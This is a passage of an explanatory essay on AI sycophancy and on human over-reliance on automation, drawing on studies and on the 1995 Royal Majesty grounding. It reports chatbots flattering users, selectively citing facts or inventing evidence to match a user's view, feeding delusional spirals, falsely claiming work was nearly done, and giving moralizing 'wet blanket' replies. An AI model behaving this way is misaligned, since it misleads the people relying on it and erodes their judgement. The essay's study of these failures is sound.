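Developers of newer models report more progress, by their own measurements. Willison (2026) quotes figures from Anthropic, whose automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The share was higher when the subject was relationships (25%) or spirituality (38%). Anthropic then added training data on personal guidance, and its Opus 4.7 model was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Sycophancy also fell on other subjects.

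A model that becomes less sycophantic may also become less warm. Anthropic's assessment of another model, Sonnet 5, reports much less sycophancy than in its predecessor but slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. A captain who is lectured whenever she proposes something may stop asking. These results suggest that a pleasant manner doesn't inevitably bring sycophancy, but they come from the company that sells the models, and they don't measure the effect of making those models warmer.

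### What agreement does to the person who hears it

The evidence so far is about models' answers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, also studied the people who receive them. Their broader concept, social sycophancy, covers approving of a user's actions and self-image as well as agreeing with factual claims.

The researchers first tested 11 models, which approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of 2,000 questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others vote on whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only cases where the voters had decided against the writer, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The Decoder describes one case in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top human answer explained that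 visitors are meant to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where other people had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI over eight rounds. Afterwards, everyone rated from 1 to 7 how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how much a sycophantic reply changed these ratings.

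| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People also preferred the AI that agreed with them. In the live conversation and the experiment on style, they trusted it 6% to 9% more and said they were 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. Some called it "objective" or "fair" when it was only repeating their own view. If developers train models on ratings like these, they will reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

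A warm, human-like style did not significantly change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. This matters for the captain because the shipowner could switch off the AI's friendly manner without changing how much it agrees with the captain. People trusted a reply labelled as AI-generated less than one they thought a person had written, but it affected their judgement just as much.

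The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral reply, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The differences could therefore come from approval making people surer of themselves, disapproval making them less sure, or both. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been at fault, so the agreeable AI may sometimes have been right. The researchers also measured intentions after one encounter and didn't check whether people later apologised or came back to the AI.

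Still, the captain hasn't settled her quarrel with the second engineer, and the AI has only her account of it. If it assures her that she was right to be harsh, she may not apologise, and he may be slower to tell her the next time he hears something odd in the engine room.

### What an endorsement is worth

Agreement also does harm by making a second opinion less informative. Suppose the captain has a plan and is 70% sure it is right. She asks the AI, which either endorses it or objects.

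A discerning AI endorses 90% of right plans and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 plans like hers, 70 are right and 30 are wrong, so it endorses 63 right plans and 3 wrong ones. Since 63 of the 66 plans it endorses are right, its endorsement should raise her confidence to 95.5%.

An agreeable AI endorses 95% of right plans and 60% of wrong ones, or on average 66.5 of the 70 right plans and 18 of the 30 wrong ones. Its endorsement should raise her confidence only to 66.5 ÷ 84.5, or 78.7%. If she mistakes the agreeable AI for the discerning one, she will be overconfident by almost 17 percentage points. She would expect about 4 of the 84.5 endorsed plans to be wrong, when on average 18 would be.

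An objection, by contrast, should lower the captain's confidence by almost the same amount whichever AI makes it, from 70% to about 21% for the discerning AI and about 23% for the agreeable one. The agreeable AI rarely objects to a right plan, so the captain should take its objections seriously. But it objects to only 12 of the 30 wrong plans, while the discerning AI objects to 27.

A user can't tell from a single answer whether her AI is agreeable or discerning, since either might say "That sounds right to me." A high approval rate is a clue that it is agreeable, because the agreeable AI approves about 85% of her plans and the discerning one 66%. But good plans could also raise the rate, and she will probably prefer that explanation.

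Asking again could make things worse. An AI that agreed because she sounded sure will probably agree again for the same reason, and its second answer would then give her almost no new evidence. But if she treats that answer as independent evidence from a discerning AI, her confidence rises to 99.5%.

### When belief and agreement reinforce each other

In a long conversation, the user's opinion becomes part of the text from which the model generates its next reply. Dohnány and colleagues propose that this can create a feedback loop in which the chatbot validates a user's suspicion, the user states it more strongly, and the stronger statement makes further validation more likely. Their paper's title refers to folie à deux, a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

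A test of this idea used 300 simulated conversations about a worrying event at work, with GPT-4o-mini playing both the user and the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This shows that a model's replies can drift with what the user says, but not how a person would react, because the user was also a model.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, approached the problem mathematically. Their simulated user updates her beliefs perfectly from the evidence she thinks she has. She starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one. In each round:

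1. She states an opinion, choosing each claim as often as she currently believes it.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make something up.
4. She updates her belief as though the chatbot were impartial, and the next round begins.

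The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it was significantly more common even when only 10% of the replies were sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, it happened half the time, because the user received no real evidence and became certain of whichever claim she had favoured early on.

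Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence reduced the problem but did not end it, because the chatbot could still choose which true facts to mention. Suppose the bearing's vibration is rising and its temperature is steady. Without saying anything false, the AI could mention only the temperature if the captain says the bearing will last, or only the vibration if she says she is worried.

Warning the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also partly helped. She remained at increased risk when 10% to 50% of the replies were sycophantic. Above that, the agreement became so obvious that she learned to discount it. A moderately agreeable adviser may therefore mislead a wary user more than an obviously sycophantic one would.

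Chandra and colleagues argue that if an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, ordinary people probably are too. That doesn't quite follow, because their ideal reasoner has no source of information except the chatbot. A real captain can open the engine, and if the bearing seizes, she will find out whatever she and the AI have agreed. The loop seems more dangerous for questions she can't settle by checking anything aboard, such as whether the first officer is undermining her. She could discuss that with the AI every night for a month and become more certain each time without learning anything new about him.

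### Reported delusions

Some users have come to hold extreme false beliefs during long exchanges with chatbots. Chandra and colleagues recount press reports about Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. Allan Brooks became convinced he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men eventually suspected their chatbots of flattering them, but their beliefs continued to grow. The Human Line Project, which collects such accounts, had documented almost 300 cases by the time Chandra and colleagues wrote.

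*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages, for instance by telling someone that an idea could be worth billions. The chatbots also sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's beliefs.

These records show that agreement and delusion occurred together and make the proposed loop plausible, but they can't establish how often the chatbot caused the delusion. Someone who is becoming manic may talk to a chatbot for hours because of the mania, and their grandiose messages may prompt grandiose replies. Two of Dohnány's collaborators are clinicians who have seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis or mania, but the group still says that cause is difficult to infer from such reports.

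The number of users makes the 300 reports even harder to interpret. Dohnány and colleagues put ChatGPT's users at 700 million a week. If one in 10,000 of them had a first episode of psychosis each year for reasons unrelated to AI, that would be about 70,000 people, and many would probably mention their beliefs to the chatbot. Many of the 300 reports could therefore be coincidences. The reports could also be a small fraction of the cases in which a chatbot made things worse, since most families never contact a journalist or a support group.

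Researchers can't ethically try to induce delusions in volunteers. They could instead study a change that reaches millions of users at once, such as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. They would check whether signs of delusion in conversations became more common after the update's release and less common after its removal. OpenAI would have to do that analysis or give outside researchers access to the conversation records.

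## How familiarity weakens checking

People can stop checking a machine even if it has never flattered them or spoken to them. Psychologists and engineers studied this in cockpits and control rooms decades before anyone could confide in a chatbot. Their research, nearly all of it on machines that do not seem warm, bears directly on the claim that people check a machine less the longer they use it.

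### Complacency, automation bias and loss of skill

The captain could miss an overheating bearing in several ways. She may not check the temperature because the AI is monitoring it. This is automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less than its chance of failure warrants. Or she may dismiss a high reading because the AI has reported no fault. This is automation bias, which means relying on an automated aid's output instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself. She may also look carefully and take the reading seriously but not know what it means, because she hasn't diagnosed a fault herself for a year. This is loss of skill, which paying more attention wouldn't fix.

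An early experiment on complacency was *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. Non-pilots used a simple flight simulation, steering and managing the fuel by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges and dealt with faults. The participants also had to catch the faults it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and varied over time for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people with the varying one. But when watching the gauges was their only job, people caught failures efficiently with either system.

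So complacency set in within half an hour, and the participants had no reason to like or dislike the system. It also occurred only when they had other tasks to do, as a captain always does. The psychologist Neville Moray later objected that missing a failure doesn't prove complacency. Someone with three tasks ought to look least often at the one that needs least attention, and will sometimes be looking elsewhere when it goes wrong. To prove complacency, a researcher has to show that the person looked less often than the failure rate justified.

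Loss of skill was a central concern of *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay on industrial control rooms by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Designers automate a plant partly because they think people are unreliable, but still leave people the tasks they couldn't automate, which usually include taking over in an emergency. The operators get little practice at running the plant, yet they need more skill than before because they take over only when something unusual has happened. Bainbridge pointed out that the automated plants of her time still depended on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience.

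She also saw a difficulty with monitoring. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, and then asks a person to judge whether they are right. The captain faces this problem whenever the AI finds a pattern in the vibration readings that she can't see.

Some recent evidence of lost skill comes from a 2025 study of doctors who used AI in bowel examinations (Budzyń and colleagues, cited in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, 2026). In examinations without AI, the doctors found growths that can turn into cancer in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced the system, and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall.

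### The Royal Majesty

The best-documented case at sea is the 1995 grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. In *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the event from instrument records and the officers' testimony.

The Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June with 1,509 people aboard. An autopilot steered it along a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver to correct for wind and current. About 52 minutes later, the receiver's antenna cable came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading without correcting for wind and current.

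The receiver signaled the change with a one-second series of chirps and with the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a screen about three inches across. But the receiver was in the chart room behind the bridge, where the officer on watch probably couldn't hear it, and the installers hadn't connected the louder alarm it could have set off. The receiver also flagged its data to the autopilot as invalid, but the autopilot's designers hadn't programmed it to read that flag, so it steered by the estimates as if they came from satellites. Wind and sea pushed the ship off its track at an average of about half a mile an hour. More than 34 hours after leaving Bermuda, it ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million.

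The officers still made checks. They plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, and the captain visited or telephoned the bridge several times in each watch. But most of these checks used the same faulty information.

| Check | Source of its information | Could it reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly plot on the chart | GPS receiver | No |
| Ship's position on the electronic map | GPS receiver | No |
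| Position alarm | GPS receiver and autopilot, both using the same speed and compass data | No |
| Loran-C, a radio navigation system | Transmitters on land | Yes |
| Depth alarm | Echo sounder | Yes, but someone had left it set to zero |
| Lookouts | Their own eyes | Yes |

The position alarm, which looked like an independent check, sounded if the autopilot's own estimate of the ship's position differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. Once the cable failed, both positions were estimates from the same speed and compass readings, so they agreed almost perfectly. In the rule for when a check is worth making, the chance that the alarm would catch this error was therefore zero.

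The officers copied the coordinates for their hourly plot from the same small screen that showed "DR" and "SOL". They later testified that they knew what the letters meant but had not seen them. Twelve years earlier, Bainbridge had observed that employers often try to keep operators alert by having them log readings, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Loran-C gave the right position at the place where the ship ran aground, and the investigators found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The chief officer said he compared its position with the GPS position at five and six o'clock that evening and found them about a mile apart. By then the ship was probably more than ten miles off its track. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

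The officers on the bridge explained away or ignored other evidence that evening. The chief officer was expecting a buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes, and when an object appeared on the radar at about the expected time, bearing and distance, he took it for that buoy. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 15 miles to the west. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it, but he thought he didn't need to confirm which buoy it was because the displays showed the ship on course.

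The second officer took over at eight and never saw the next buoy. He told the master he had seen it, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and thought that perhaps the radar hadn't picked it up. Lookouts reported a yellow light, several high red lights, which were on Nantucket, and then blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged each report but did nothing. If he had looked at the depth readings, or if someone had set the alarm to its usual three metres, he might have known something was wrong as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

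The accident involved both complacency and automation bias. The officers failed to monitor the receiver and then gave its position more weight than everything they could see or hear. The NTSB wrote that they were "sailing the map display". It also suggested that they may have thought they did not need a second source of position because the GPS had been reliable for three and a half years.

The officers' experience of GPS faults may also have misled them. When the satellite signal was poor, the electronic map jumped about and the position alarm usually went off, typically for a few minutes. The crew called this "chopping" and had learned to recognise GPS trouble by it, but the loose cable caused neither the jumping nor the alarm. "DR" and "SOL" had also appeared during every episode of chopping, so the officers were used to ignoring them.

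Long experience with the equipment can't be the whole explanation. The chief officer had spent about two and a half years on the ship's bridge, but the second officer, who ignored the most warnings, had joined on 1 May and had been standing watches alone for less than three weeks. He had learned the job from colleagues who relied on the GPS. A newcomer can pick up a crew's habit of not checking long before he has enough evidence to justify it. The NTSB also blamed poor training and the design of the bridge equipment, so we can't tell from the grounding how much familiarity alone contributed.

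### What a talking AI would have changed

A talking AI could have prevented the first failure if its developers had connected it to the receiver's status signal. At each change of watch, it could have told the incoming officer that it had received no satellite position since one o'clock and that the position on the chart was an estimate. With access to Loran-C, it could have compared the two positions every minute without lapses in attention. When the lookouts reported high red lights, it could have searched the chart for a match and found the radio towers on Nantucket.

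Those benefits depend on which data the AI receives. The autopilot received the warning that the data were invalid, but its software did not act on it. An AI that received only the coordinates would have given the wrong position in clear, confident English. A loud alarm that kept sounding until someone switched it off would probably have prevented this failure without an AI.

A talking AI might have made it easier for the officers to explain away the warning signs. If the chief officer had asked it whether the object on the radar was the buoy, an AI that relied on the GPS position would probably have said yes and cited the matching time, bearing and distance. The second officer had to think of his own excuse for the missing buoy, but an AI could have offered him several better ones, such as that the buoy had drifted from its mooring or that its radar reflector was damaged. A sycophantic AI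 would have been most likely to offer these excuses when he sounded sure of the ship's position.

It is harder to guess whether he would have listened to a spoken warning. He had already ignored several from lookouts whose only job was to watch the sea. He might have taken the AI's warning more seriously because he trusted instruments over people, or he might have acknowledged it and carried on.

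### What a good record proves

If the officers reasoned from the GPS receiver's record, they weren't being foolish, because a good record is the best reason anyone has to check less. The captain could argue in the same way about her AI:

1. She has checked many of its answers and found no errors.
2. If it were often wrong, she would probably have found one by now.
3. Its next answers will be like the ones she has checked.
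4. So it will rarely be wrong, and she can spend her time on something else.

Statistics can put a number on this argument. If the AI is wrong with probability p each time, and one error doesn't make another more likely, the chance that n answers in a row are all right is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the error rate is 1% or more, the chance of 300 right answers in a row is at most about 5%. After 300 checked answers without an error, the captain can therefore take about 1% as a 95% upper bound on the error rate. For n checked answers without an error, the bound is about 3/n, so if she has really checked only 30, it is about 10%.

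The shortcut gives too high a result when n is very small, so the table uses the exact formula. The table assumes that the AI gives a position every hour and that the captain has received 54 engine diagnoses, four of which the engineers have tested.

| Task | Answers received | Answers checked, all right | Upper bound on error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's position, over four months | About 2,900 | 500 | 0.6% |
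| Cause of engine vibration, over four months | 54 | 4 | 53% |
| Ship's position, in the week after an update | 168 | 10 | 26% |

An upper bound isn't a best guess, and the AI may be much better at diagnosing vibration than 53% suggests.

The 2,400 positions the captain hasn't checked make the AI more familiar to her but give her almost no evidence that it is reliable. If she checks less as it becomes more familiar, she gathers evidence more slowly while her confidence rises.

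The quality of the checks matters as well as the number. If each check would catch only half of any errors, 300 checks provide as much evidence as 150 perfect ones, and the upper bound on the error rate rises to 2%. The Royal Majesty's officers plotted more than 30 positions after the cable came loose, and every plot seemed to confirm that the ship was on course. But the plots couldn't have revealed the fault, so they were no evidence that it hadn't happened.

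The assumption that future answers will resemble past ones can also fail. An update may change the system, which is why the bound in the last row is so high, although the earlier record is still some evidence of reliability if the update was small. The task may also change. Five hundred correct positions in the open ocean are weaker evidence that the system will be right near a coast where something interferes with the signal. The record also consists mostly of common problems, while the captain most needs advice about rare ones.

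The formula also doesn't account for the fact that errors can come in runs. A loose sensor could make ten diagnoses wrong in a row, so 300 checks made during one calm week amount to far fewer than 300 independent tests.

Even a sound record doesn't justify dropping every check. Suppose a ship has made 300 crossings without losing its position. That record is still consistent with a failure on one crossing in a hundred. If each failure led to a $7 million grounding, the average loss could be as high as $70,000 a crossing, and a glance at Loran-C takes about a minute. A good record can justify skipping expensive checks, such as opening an engine, while quick ones remain worth doing.

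### How often people question a chatbot

Records of real conversations partly show what people do with answers they could check. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. The pairs came from ShareChat, a collection of conversations people had shared publicly, and WildChat, whose users had agreed to let researchers collect their ChatGPT conversations.

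A language model sorted the users' replies. A reply counted as checking if it asked for evidence or confirmation (for example, "Are you sure?"), as challenging if it disputed the answer or proposed a different one, and as accepting if the user carried on without doing either. In 368,644 pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could in principle be checked, and 28.7% of these replies were checking or challenging.

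Many of the answers accepted in the other 71.3% were presumably right, so that figure isn't a rate of over-reliance. It would also include anyone who looked up an answer elsewhere, found it correct and moved on. But "Are you sure?" counts as checking, and it only sends the question back to the system that gave the answer, so it isn't an independent check. The true rate of useful checking could therefore be higher or lower than 28.7%.

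The chatbots often made their answers sound well supported without giving users a source to check. According to Biswas and Lin, 31.9% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, while 1.33% contained a web address. Their software for detecting these appeals made many mistakes, so the true ratio is probably smaller than 24 to one, but the gap is still large. If the ship's AI mentioned "maintenance studies" of worn bearings, the captain couldn't tell whether those studies existed.

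Most of the questioning took place in a minority of conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned at least about 71% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when users asked for technical help (14.0%) than when they asked for writing help (5.2%). In technical conversations, users were slightly more likely to ask for support, and less likely to object, when the answer expressed uncertainty.

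Questioning one answer didn't make people much more likely to question the next. People who questioned one answer were about 25 percentage points more likely to question the following one, but mostly because some conversations contained more questioning throughout. Within a single conversation, estimates ranged from about 3 points less likely to 8 points more likely, depending on the method.

These records can't show whether people check less as they get to know a chatbot, because Biswas and Lin report no measure of users' experience with it. Their main results don't distinguish people on their first day from people in their third year.

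### Cognitive surrender

An experimenter has to control an answer's accuracy to learn what happens when it is wrong. Shaw and Nave did this in three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants solved puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

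Some participants worked alone, while others could consult an AI chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some questions and wrong on others. People consulted it on more than half the questions. In the first experiment, those with access scored 25 percentage points higher than people working alone when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made people more confident, even after errors.

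The later experiments added either time pressure or payment for each right answer, with feedback. These changes affected overall performance, but a faulty chatbot still made people less accurate. People who trusted AI more tended to follow it more, as did people who scored lower on reasoning ability or on enjoyment of effortful thought.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working out their own. They distinguish it from offloading, as when someone uses a calculator for a sum but still decides how to solve the problem. The results are good evidence that people followed wrong answers, but weaker evidence that they hardly thought about them, because someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and was convinced would have made the same mistake.

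People can also benefit from following an AI this readily. If the effects in the first experiment held for any mix of right and wrong answers, access to the chatbot would raise overall accuracy whenever the chatbot was right more than 37.5% of the time. If it was right nine times in ten, the average gain would be 21 percentage points (0.9 × 25 − 0.1 × 15). The captain could still be worse off for surrendering to her AI if its few errors were about the engine and its many right answers were about trivial things.

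These people may have used other chatbots at home, but none of them had spent four months talking to this one. If people accept wrong answers so readily from a chatbot they have just started using, weak checking doesn't require familiarity, and familiarity may have less room to weaken checking further.

### People who keep using an AI after it fails

Even a bad failure doesn't reliably put people off using AI, which makes familiarity more of a worry. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), Beacock, Xu and colleagues studied 51 daily users of AI chatbots in the United States, Germany and Singapore in 2025, through diaries, interviews and observation at home and at work. Many of those who felt that AI had made them more capable kept using it much as before after it failed them, sometimes badly.

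One business owner asked a chatbot for a presentation to investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed to produce it with ten hours left before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot, which she credited with helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. A medical student discovered only after a long exchange that a chatbot had invented a key figure in its investment advice. He laughed it off, telling the researchers that "trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place", and said the incident had not made him more cautious.

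He was right to think the chatbot unreliable, but he still discussed the figure at length before checking it.

The study shows that people kept using AI, which doesn't mean they kept believing it. The business owner could sensibly keep a useful tool and double-check its promises from then on. Beacock and colleagues chose people who already used AI daily, which excluded anyone who had given up on it after a failure. Several of the researchers worked at Google, which makes a widely used chatbot.

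Some findings fit the captain's situation. People whose lives were unstable or unpredictable tended to use AI in more areas, including sensitive ones, and were more likely to have emotional conversations with it. One woman who had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from family and friends called the AI her "advisor", among other things. The captain also has few other people to turn to, so she would lose much more by giving up the AI after one bad diagnosis than someone with a choice of engineers would.

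Some participants were already worried about losing skills. A man who used AI to analyse data caught himself wanting to ask it for a simple sum and told himself to do it in his head. The researchers didn't test whether his arithmetic had got worse.

### Checking less often but better

Experienced users may check less because they have learned where to look for errors. A new officer might read every line the AI produces, while an experienced one reads only the kinds of lines that have caused problems before. Counting checks would make the experienced officer look careless even if he caught more errors.

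Data from programmers give this reading some support. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software on their computers. Users can approve each action, or they can let the agent act without approval and interrupt it when they see a problem. New users let it take all its actions without approval in about 20% of sessions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that this share rises to more than 40% among users who have had roughly 750 sessions.

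Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from reviewing each action to stepping in when needed. It acknowledges that automatic approval may have risen partly because the software asks for approval by default and some people take a while to change the setting.

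The rise in interruptions counts against the idea that familiarity simply makes people passive. But experienced users don't necessarily supervise better, because the figures don't include how many errors either group caught. Experienced users may also give the agent longer tasks. If their turns lasted twice as long as new users' turns, interrupting 9% of them would mean slightly fewer interruptions per hour of work than interrupting 5% of the shorter turns. And people with 750 sessions liked the agent enough to stay, so they may have supervised it differently from the start.

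Reviewing every action may be a weak safeguard, because someone who clicks "approve" two hundred times in an afternoon may have stopped reading by the twentieth. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* claims that fewer harmful actions occurred in sessions where software decided which actions to block than in sessions where users approved actions by hand. It adds that the software blocked actions at the same rate however long a session lasted. This is a company's evidence about its own product, drawn only from sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, and an AI model rated the harm. Still, it fits Bainbridge's point about logs, since a person can approve an action without taking it in.

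A made-up example shows how checking fewer actions could catch more errors, and how that advantage could disappear. An agent takes 100 actions, 10 of them wrong. A beginner glances at all 100 and notices one error in five, so he catches 2. An expert examines only 30 actions, of the kind that usually go wrong. These include 8 of the 10 errors, and she notices three-quarters of the errors she examines, so she catches 6. Then an update changes where the errors occur, and the 30 actions she examines include only 2 of them. She now catches one or two, no better than the beginner, and she can't tell from experience that anything has changed.

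To become an expert like this, a person needs to find out quickly and often which answers were wrong. Programmers can do this by running the code to see whether it works. Their mistakes are also usually easy to undo. The AI newsletter Latent Space reports that, in the same Anthropic study, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. The captain gets quick, frequent feedback about the ship's position, so she could plausibly learn when to double-check the AI's positions, but she gets almost none about bearings.

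The master of the Royal Majesty had been going to sea for 32 years, and he checked selectively. He left the hourly plotting to his officers and asked them about the two buoys that would confirm the ship was in the right place. These were good questions, but both officers answered them with the help of the GPS.

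## Ways to keep judgement and oversight

A sensible remedy can fail if it doesn't address the error that occurred, as happened with the questions about the buoys on the Royal Majesty. Reminding the captain that her AI isn't human won't correct a badly fitted sensor, and a second sensor won't help if she asks leading questions. A remedy can also do more harm than good if it takes too much time or leads people to reject good advice.

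### Deciding before asking

The easiest remedy is for the captain to write down her own diagnosis, and how sure she is of it, before she hears the AI's. This is meant to reduce automation bias, since she may look only for signs of a worn bearing once the AI has suggested one. Her notes will also show how often she changed her mind after hearing the AI's diagnosis, and whether she was right to.

The evidence for "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer, is fairly good but mixed. According to research summarised in *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, making people commit to a judgement first or withholding information from them reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations did. But three forcing methods failed in a study of 373 people who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, particularly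 among those who don't enjoy effortful thought.

The order in which people see evidence also matters. In *First Impressions* (2026), people gave their opinions of products after reading customers' reviews and an AI summary. The summary influenced them more when they read it before the reviews, while the reviews had the same influence in either order. This finding may not apply to engines, but the captain could easily look at the vibration readings before the AI's interpretation.

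People who decide first can still be swayed by advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made estimates from tissue samples alone, then again with an AI's advice. On average, they moved about halfway to the AI's figure (a weight of advice of 0.51), and they relied on it more under time pressure. Writing down her own view first may therefore protect the captain least in an emergency.

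It also doesn't help when she and the AI make the same mistake. In *What's the Difference?* (2026), 81 people each diagnosed eight medical cases and then heard an AI's recommendation. They took an average of 6.0 seconds to decide when it contradicted their diagnosis and 2.7 seconds when it confirmed it. Even when they kept their first answer, the change in their confidence was about one point higher on a seven-point scale after confirmation than after contradiction. If one faulty sensor misleads both the captain and the AI, their agreement will make her more confident and quicker to act.

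### A source that does not share the AI's inputs

To catch a faulty sensor, the captain needs a source of information that doesn't rely on that sensor. Suppose there is again a 5% chance that the AI is wrong to expect the bearing to last until port, and an engineer checks the bearing by feeling its housing and listening to it. This rough test gives the right answer four times in five, and its errors are unrelated to the AI's.

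| In 100 such cases | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer agrees with the AI | 76 | 1 |
| Engineer disagrees | 19 | 4 |

If the engineer agrees, the chance that the AI is wrong falls from 5% to about 1.3%. If he disagrees, it rises to about 17%. A rough test can therefore be very useful, even though the engineer is wrong more often than the AI. But if he only rereads the same sensor, his agreement leaves the chance at 5%.

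The captain shouldn't always side with the engineer, because the AI is right in 19 of the 23 disagreements. When the AI and the engineer disagree, she has reason to have the engine opened and inspected.

### Asking for the case against

The captain can also ask the AI to argue against her plan. This is meant to counter sycophancy and the selective reporting of true facts that Chandra and colleagues modelled. But a language model can write a case against almost any plan, so its objections are weak evidence that her plan is wrong. They are more useful if they include something she can check, such as a steady temperature that doesn't fit a worn bearing. Asking "What could explain these readings?" before she reveals her own view is better still, because the AI then has no opinion to agree with.

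A trial of a similar idea had disappointing results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving feedback, some participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if one of its steps changed, some did both, and some did neither.

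The people who examined assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but the difference was statistically significant only compared with the what-if group, not with people who had no exercise. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group was less accurate than the group with no exercise. Participants rated the combination of both exercises as the most helpful, but it did not detectably reduce over-reliance. People can answer thoughtful questions about a plan without finding its faults, so feeling that they have thought critically is a poor guide to whether they have found them.

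### Sixty random checks

These methods protect only the answers that the captain thinks to question. To learn about the others, she can check a random sample. If 5% of the AI's answers are wrong, each randomly chosen answer has a 95% chance of being right, and the chance that all 60 in a sample are right is

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

So 60 checks have about a 95% chance of catching at least one error, provided that each check catches any error present. If checks catch only half the errors present, the chance falls to 78%. It also falls if the AI is better than she feared. With an error rate of 1%, 60 perfect checks have only a 45% chance of finding an error.

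Sixty checks over four months is one every second day. The captain could use dice to pick one of the AI's recent routine answers, such as a fuel figure, a spare part or a date in the maintenance log, and have someone check it against the original record. If she chose for herself, she would probably pick answers that were easy to check or already looked odd. At ten minutes each, the checks would take ten hours in total. If they found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 5% by the 3/n rule.

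Random checks are a poor way to protect the engine. Opening it 60 times at six hours each would stop the ship for 15 days, and the AI has made only 54 vibration diagnoses to check. Checking a sample of routine answers would also reveal little about the AI's skill with bearings. It would give a rough error rate, which can't show whether the AI is wrong tonight.

### Explanations, sources and expressed doubt

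Designers often add explanations so that users can judge an AI's answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations and links to sources with 308 people. Participants answered hard factual questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

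| What came with Theta's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

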